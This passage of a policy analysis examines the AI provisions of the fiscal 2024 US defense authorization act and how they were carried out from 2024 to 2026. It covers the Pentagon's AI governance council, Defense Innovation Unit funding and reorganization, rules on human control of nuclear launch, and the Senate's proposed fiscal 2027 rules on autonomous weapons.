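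Under the last of the four duties, the Secretary must clarify guidance on when humans should intervene, and what their role should be, when algorithms generate "offensive or lethal courses of action for tactical operations". A course of action is a plan that staff propose to a commander, such as striking a bridge with artillery before moving troops across a river. Directive 3000.09 largely does not cover this use of AI, because an algorithm that only drafts the plan is not a weapon.

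The clause covers the planning of tactical operations, a narrower subject than the "human oversight of autonomous systems" that AGORA's summary describes. It sets no minimum level of human involvement, so clear guidance that let a commander approve a list of AI-generated strikes after a brief glance might comply.

Everything in Section 1544 was due within 120 days, by 20 April 2024, with a briefing to Congress 30 days later. That is very little time for a department of this size to write a generative AI strategy, let alone carry out a security plan for every model it uses. Congress may have set the date more to force an early start than because it expected the department to finish everything by then.

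### From "functioning responsibly" to passing a test

Section 1544(b) keeps the House's process for fixing or stopping AI that falls short, but changes the standard. The department must assess whether a system complies with a framework for testing and evaluation, rather than whether it is "functioning responsibly". The framework must put "responsible artificial intelligence principles" into practice, and CDAO must validate and select it.

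The new standard is easier to apply because officials can check whether a logistics program met a required error rate, while they could disagree about whether it is functioning responsibly. Vendors can also find out in advance what requirements they have to meet.

The change makes the requirement narrower. A system could pass every test in the framework and still behave badly in a situation the tests didn't cover, and that behavior alone would not trigger a duty to fix it under the Act. The House's vaguer phrase would have covered this case. The choice of framework also gives a lot of control to CDAO, which has a reason to be lenient because it buys AI and encourages the rest of the department to adopt it. The House version had a similar problem, because the Secretary would have written the criteria.

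The conferees kept the duty to stop using a system that the department can't fix, and they added no waiver for urgent military need. But the section doesn't set how often the department must assess a system, or require it to assess every system before use. The duty applies only to systems that the department has assessed, so its effect depends on how widely the department applies the process.

Unlike the House text, the Act requires the department, when judging compliance, to consider weaknesses in military systems that AI from China, Russia or other adversaries could exploit. This ties the responsible use of AI to security, which probably made the process easier to defend to members who might have seen it as a constraint on the military.

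### A council to oversee AI policy

Section 1521 gives CDAO access to, and control over, any data that any part of the department collects or uses, subject to earlier law. AI systems depend on data, and military offices tend to guard theirs, so this could be one of the Act's more important grants of power. Section 1544 requires the Secretary to issue guidance on how CDAO should use this power.

The same section creates the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer Governing Council, which CDAO chairs. Its members include four under secretaries, the chief information officer, the Joint Staff's communications directorate and the acquisition head of each military department. They also include the director of the Pentagon's cost-analysis office, a post the House had voted to abolish.

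The council must meet at least twice a year. Its duties include simplifying the department's AI organization, issuing ethical guidance, reducing unintended bias in algorithms and running an AI education program for staff. It can review AI spending to check that investments follow the department's policies, but only "to the extent the head of the Council considers necessary", and AGORA's copy of the section does not give it power to block programs that break those policies. Its first report to Congress was due after 180 days, and further reports are due at least every 18 months. Its members are senior enough to settle disputes between offices, but they may meet only twice a year and are unlikely to examine individual systems closely.

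### Autonomous weapons and nuclear launch

The conferees accepted the House's request for information on autonomous weapons. Section 251 requires the Defense Department to brief Congress after it changes its directives on autonomy in weapon systems, according to the section-by-section summary on LegiList, a legislation website. The rules for approving a weapon under Directive 3000.09 did not change.

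The House did not include Lieu's nuclear language in the bill it sent to conference, so the conferees had no House provision on it to accept or reject. Its absence from the Act is therefore poor evidence of what they thought of the idea. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Final Summary* (2023) traces 16 nuclear weapons provisions through the House, the Senate and the conference, and none concerns human control of a launch.

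The promise to keep a human in the loop in nuclear command, control and communications remained a policy and did not become law. The closest provision is Section 1631, which the conferees took from the House. It creates a "major force program", a category in the defense budget, for these systems. This will make it easier for lawmakers to see what the department spends on them, but it doesn't limit how far the department may automate them. The guidance on lethal courses of action in Section 1544 doesn't set such a limit either, since it covers tactical operations.

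### Does the Act regulate military AI?

Only in a limited sense. A few clauses bind what the department does with money or technology:

- CDAO may not exceed $75 million a year in new contracts under its special buying authority.
- The department must stop using an AI system that fails the selected framework and that it can't fix.
- It must make suitable commercial language models available on classified networks, where appropriate.
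- It must run the refueling pilot, and the Navy must demonstrate an AI platform that analyzes ship maintenance data.

Only the second of these resembles ordinary regulation, which sets a standard and a consequence for failing it. Section 913 and the council change who is in charge, which may influence decisions about AI but doesn't prescribe them. The department must hold the prize competition but doesn't have to use the winning tools.

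Most of the other AI sections call for plans, guidance, studies or briefings. These include the generative AI strategy, the guidance on human oversight of attack planning, the vulnerability study and, in practice, the bug bounty. None of the AI sections bans a type of weapon or requires outside approval before the department fields a system. They also impose almost no direct requirements on AI companies, beyond contract terms that allow for the bug bounty.

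A policy on generative AI binds service members once the Secretary issues it, so Congress was making the department regulate itself. In 2023 the department arguably knew more than Congress about where such rules were needed. But Congress put little pressure behind its request for the policy. Elsewhere in the Act, it withheld 30 percent of the travel money for the Army Secretary's office until the Army delivered an analysis of a helicopter program. It attached no such penalty to any deadline in Sections 1541 to 1545.

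## What has been carried out or changed from 2024 to 2026

The Act set no penalties for missing its AI deadlines, and little of the Pentagon's response to them is public. Much more is public about changes at the Defense Innovation Unit. Its funding grew fivefold in a year, and the Pentagon then put it back under the official it used to report to. Congress also took up nuclear launch and autonomous weapons again, and in June 2026 a Senate committee proposed binding rules on both.

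### The four AI deadlines

| Duty | Due | Public record |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy, security and guidance duties (Section 1544) | 20 April 2024 | No published guidance is easy to find |
| Bug bounty plan (Section 1542) | 19 June 2024 | Delivery not established; CDAO ran a related "bias bounty" |
| Detection and watermarking prize (Section 1543) | 17 September 2024 | No sign of a competition; authority ended on 31 December 2025 |
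| Vulnerability study (Section 1545) | 22 December 2024 | Delivery not established |

Of these, the lack of any public record of the prize competition is the strongest sign that a provision was not carried out, though it isn't proof. The competition was meant to be open to companies and universities, so the department would have had to advertise it, unlike an internal plan. The department can no longer start a new competition under Section 1543.

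The department was willing to run prize competitions for technology it wanted. In 2025, DIU, the Navy and a Pentagon group on autonomous warfare launched a $100 million prize challenge for ways to task and coordinate autonomous systems. In *Science, Technology, and Innovation Posture* (2026), DIU's director, Owen West, told a House subcommittee that it was the department's largest prize challenge ever.

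Compliance with the fourteen duties in Section 1544 is harder to judge because officials can write plans and guidance without publishing them. The closest audit evidence dates from November 2024, seven months after the deadline, when the DoD Inspector General, the department's internal watchdog, recommended that CDAO complete and publish a plan for carrying out the department's 2023 AI strategy, including ways to measure progress. The Inspector General also wanted CDAO to sort through its older guidance and approve two new policy documents. The 2023 strategy had called for the plan, so its absence doesn't show that the department missed a deadline in the Act, but it suggests that CDAO was slow to turn the strategy into measurable steps.

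Guidance on buying AI was also late. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found no department-wide guidance on AI purchases, although parts of the department were already using AI.

In January 2024, CDAO and three partners, including the security company Bugcrowd, launched the first round of a "bias bounty" that invited outsiders to find biases in generative AI models, according to ExecutiveGov (2024). The launch came within about six weeks of the signing, so CDAO had probably planned it before Section 1542 became law. A bug bounty for foundational models could also look for other kinds of problems, such as security flaws that let an attacker make a model reveal classified data.

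### Five times the money for DIU

The 2024 Act gave DIU a permanent place in law, but DIU's new money came from the appropriations committees. GAO found that DIU and its related programs had $983.2 million available for fiscal 2024, up from $185 million the year before. Congress created a $589.4 million budget line for fielding without a request from the department.

This largely fixed the funding problem in Gallagher's plan. The new fielding line alone could have supplied about $59 million for each of the 10 military objectives the plan called for every year.

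Funding for this budget line has been less steady since then. The figures after 2024 come from the Pentagon's research budget tables, *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), published under the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. They cover only fielding, not DIU's other accounts.

| Fiscal year | Annual appropriations | One-time budget law of 2025 | Total for DIU fielding |
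|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $589.4 million | None | $589.4 million |
| 2025 | $576.5 million | None | $576.5 million |
| 2026 | $269.5 million | $487.3 million | $756.9 million |
| 2027 (request) | $433.9 million | None | $433.9 million |

The 2026 total was the highest so far, even though the annual appropriation included in it had fallen by more than half. Without another one-time funding law, DIU will have less to spend on fielding in 2027 even if Congress grants the full request. Congress still hadn't settled the 2027 funding by mid-November 2026, six weeks into the fiscal year. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026) was then still a draft for the committee's own use.

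Lawmakers seem to support the program. Forecast International's *Analyzing the Final FY26 Defense Appropriations Bill* (2026) reports that they added $381 million for DIU's rapid fielding initiatives. That is more than the fielding line's annual appropriation, so some of it presumably went to other accounts.

### What DIU did with the money

In December 2023, the month the Act became law, DIU formed the Defense Innovation Community of Entities, which brings together innovation offices from across the services, including the Air Force's AFWERX and the Navy's NavalX. It mainly coordinates, so it looks like a weaker version of the fielding network that Congress had just dropped. GAO found that the group generally followed six of eight good practices for collaboration but had no documented way to assess its progress.

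GAO had the same complaint about DIU itself, which by February 2025 had set no performance goals for its new strategy. DIU had announced that strategy, "DIU 3.0", in August 2023, shifting from building prototypes to fielding technology in quantity for the military's most urgent needs. That month the Pentagon also launched Replicator, an initiative to deliver new capabilities at scale within 24 months, and DIU chaired the working group that carried it out. Although 51 percent of DIU's completed prototypes had moved to production, that figure is a weak measure of the strategy's success, because a prototype can reach production and still be bought in small numbers.

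GAO made six recommendations, and its tracking page lists all of them as open. In its last recorded update, in May 2025, DIU promised to include numerical targets in its fiscal 2026 assessment. In a July 2026 interview for DefenseScoop's *DIU aims to reduce the military’s ‘cost per kill’* (2026), West was still describing plans for public "scorecards". The scorecards would show how fast DIU signs contracts and, in a later round, what it has fielded and how far it has cut costs.

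The Drone Dominance Program, which DIU helps run, is the clearest example of DIU's new role. The program began in February 2026 with $1.1 billion to spend over 18 months, and DefenseScoop reports that it is buying hundreds of thousands of cheap attack drones that fly into their targets. According to West, companies compete in four rounds called "Gauntlets". Military operators designed the contest and choose the winners, and each round is supposed to bring better drones in larger numbers at lower prices.

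This closely resembles the repeated competitions in House Section 851, which the House gave up in 2023. Less than three years later, the Pentagon was running such a competition with money from the one-time budget law, so the lack of that authority had evidently not been the main obstacle.

West has also been reorganizing DIU from seven technology portfolios to three:

- drones and autonomous warfare
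- "kill webs", which link commercial satellites, sensors and networks to command systems
- "10x" technologies, which promise very large gains in price, speed or capability

AI had its own portfolio before the change. West told DefenseScoop that it would now run through all of DIU's work.

### Back under the old boss

Section 913 got its first serious test in the second Trump administration. In August 2025 Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, took control of both DIU and CDAO, according to Breaking Defense. The Defense Innovation Unit (2026) announced in January 2026 that Michael would also remain its acting director until West's swearing-in that spring, so for a time he both directed and supervised the unit.

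Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the arrangement formal on 9 January 2026. His memo, *Transforming the Defense Innovation Ecosystem to Accelerate Warfighting Advantage* (Department of War, 2026), gave the under secretary "overall supervision" of DIU for strategy, budgets and administration. It also began making DIU a "field activity", a standing organization that provides a service across the department.

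But the memo makes this supervision subject to the powers and relationships that DIU's director has by law, and it cites the section of the US Code on DIU. DIU's director remained a "principal staff assistant", a senior official with a direct line to the department's leadership, because Congress had written that status into law. The director of the Strategic Capabilities Office, which finds new military uses for existing systems, held the same status only under a January 2025 memo, which Hegseth canceled.

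The protection is partial because the under secretary oversees DIU's resources. Michael (2026), in *Science and Technology Posture*, told the House in May that Hegseth had realigned DIU and CDAO "under my leadership". West testified the same day that DIU was both a principal staff assistant by statute and a field activity aligned with Michael's strategic direction. DIU's director can therefore take a dispute to the Secretary but has good reason not to do so often.

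CDAO lost more, because the 2024 Act did not protect its direct reporting line to the deputy secretary. CDAO selects the Act's testing framework for AI, and it now reports to an official whose main task is to get new technology into use faster.

### Generative AI by memo

The Pentagon's current push on AI comes mostly from its own decisions. Hegseth's memo refers to a strategy to make the department "an AI-first warfighting force". Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's guide for contractors, describes a set of department memos whose measures include a team to standardize how "agentic AI" (AI that carries out tasks with little supervision) gets access to the department's data. Hegseth's innovation memo cites several statutes but none of the 2024 Act's AI sections.

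The Act therefore probably didn't cause the department's shift to AI. A Secretary who wanted commercial language models on classified networks didn't need Section 1544's instruction, and a reluctant one could have complied only minimally. The Act's duties to protect those models and clarify the human role in planning attacks mattered more, because a department moving quickly is less likely to do these things without being told to.

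### Autonomous weapons under an unchanged policy

The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 still appears to be in force. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) treated it as current in summer 2026. If the department hasn't amended the directive, Section 251's duty to brief Congress on changes has never applied.

The Defense Department requested $54.6 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group for fiscal 2027, up from $225.9 million in 2026. About 98 percent of the request is "mandatory" money, which would have to come from outside the annual appropriations acts, so Congress may well provide much less. Even a small part of the request would pay for many new autonomous weapons, and approving them would not require a briefing under Section 251.

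The NDAA for fiscal 2026 includes a provision on autonomous weapons waivers, which the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, lists among the act's most notable AI measures. The institute also lists a new framework for assessing AI models and an "Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee", which Section 1535 requires. In the 2024 Act, Congress had already ordered the department to select a testing framework, so asking for another suggests that it didn't consider the matter settled.

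Other parts of the 2024 Act also got successors:

- Section 225 of the fiscal 2025 NDAA gave CDAO's Governing Council the job of identifying AI models that would threaten national security in an adversary's hands. The council must also develop ways to keep adversaries from getting them, according to ETO AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 225*.
- Section 6504 of the same act established an AI Security Center in the National Security Agency to write guidance on defending against attacks on AI systems. ETO, the research group that runs the AGORA archive, includes it in a list of that year's AI provisions. It covers some of the same ground as Section 1545's vulnerability study.
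- Section 913 of the fiscal 2026 NDAA, which shares its number with the 2024 provision on DIU, allows regional outreach centers for the unit, according to AAU's *NDAA 2026 Provisions of Note*, a summary by an association of research universities.

### The nuclear policy of December 2024

A year after Lieu's amendment failed, Congress enacted a weaker measure. Section 1638 of the fiscal 2025 NDAA makes it US policy that AI should not undermine nuclear safeguards. According to ETO AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, the policy protects how weapon systems function, the checks that an order really comes from the command authorities, and the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires "positive human actions".

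Some supporters described the enacted principle in stronger terms. The Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment* reported that nuclear weapons "must remain under meaningful human control", which was the standard in Lieu's amendment. The enacted principle differs from that standard in at least three ways.

Lieu's July 2023 text put a duty on the Secretary of Defense, whom Congress could hold responsible. Section 1638 declares a national policy but doesn't assign anyone in particular to carry it out. Its heading uses the term "sense of Congress", the usual label for an opinion without legal force.

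The two texts also cover different stages of a launch. Human control of a launch, on any reasonable reading, includes the decision to launch, while "positive human actions" are those taken after the president has decided, such as an officer turning a key. A system that retaliated with no human action would violate the principle. It is less clear how the principle applies to a crew that turns its keys on a computer's order, because the text assumes that the president made the decision.

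Section 1638 is broader than Lieu's amendment in that it covers communications as well as the launch, but those communications are orders going out to the forces. A false warning coming in to the president is more worrying, and Encode's *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* says the policy allows AI in early warning. Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the section, also calls it the first US policy on AI in nuclear command and control. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review had already promised to keep a human in the loop, so Section 1638 is more accurately described as the first such policy in statute.

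### Binding rules in the 2027 bill

The Senate Armed Services Committee went much further in its bill for fiscal 2027, which it finished marking up on 10 June 2026. According to the Arms Control Association, the bill would write Directive 3000.09's review process into law. It keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but adds that operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and shut it down. The system would have to keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The department would also have to collect reports of failures, unintended behavior and near misses.

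Target records and failure reports would especially help investigators find out why a weapon hit the wrong target. The directive's general standard is much less useful for this.

The committee's bill urges the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons technology and would create a military command for robotics and autonomous systems. Most of the language follows a bill written by Chris Coons and Jack Reed, senior Democrats on defense, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a year of public disagreements between Congress and the Pentagon, which may help explain why the committee wanted rules this time instead of more briefings.

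The bill's strict testing rule won't achieve much if the Pentagon's independent testing office has too few people to run the tests. The office would be responsible for checking that these systems work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. But the department's own budget request would cut the office's funding from $336.1 million to $112.4 million, and funding for its live-fire testing from $108.1 million to $11 million.

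The committee would ban the use of AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation" of a nuclear weapon. The Arms Control Association traces the proposed ban to the 2023 effort by Lieu, Markey, Beyer and Buck.

| Text | Legal form | Standard | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lieu's amendment, 10 July 2023 | Duty on the Secretary of Defense | "Meaningful human control" of every launch | Not enacted |
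| Section 1638, fiscal 2025 | Statement of policy | "Positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decision | Law |
| Senate committee bill, fiscal 2027 | Prohibition | No AI or autonomy in the decision to launch or detonate | Proposed |

The ban is easier to apply than Lieu's revised amendment because it prohibits machines from making one specific decision. It is also narrower than Lieu's June 2023 draft, which required human control of target selection, and it would not address false warnings from AI systems. The committee left out a proposal by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, to ban the use of AI to target nuclear weapons.

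The House is working from a different text, which its Armed Services Committee approved on 4 June (Roll Call, *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee*, 2026). By mid-October the full House had passed its version, which *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares with the Senate committee's. The nuclear ban and the weapons rules could still be dropped when the two chambers negotiate, a stage that Lieu's 2023 amendment never reached.
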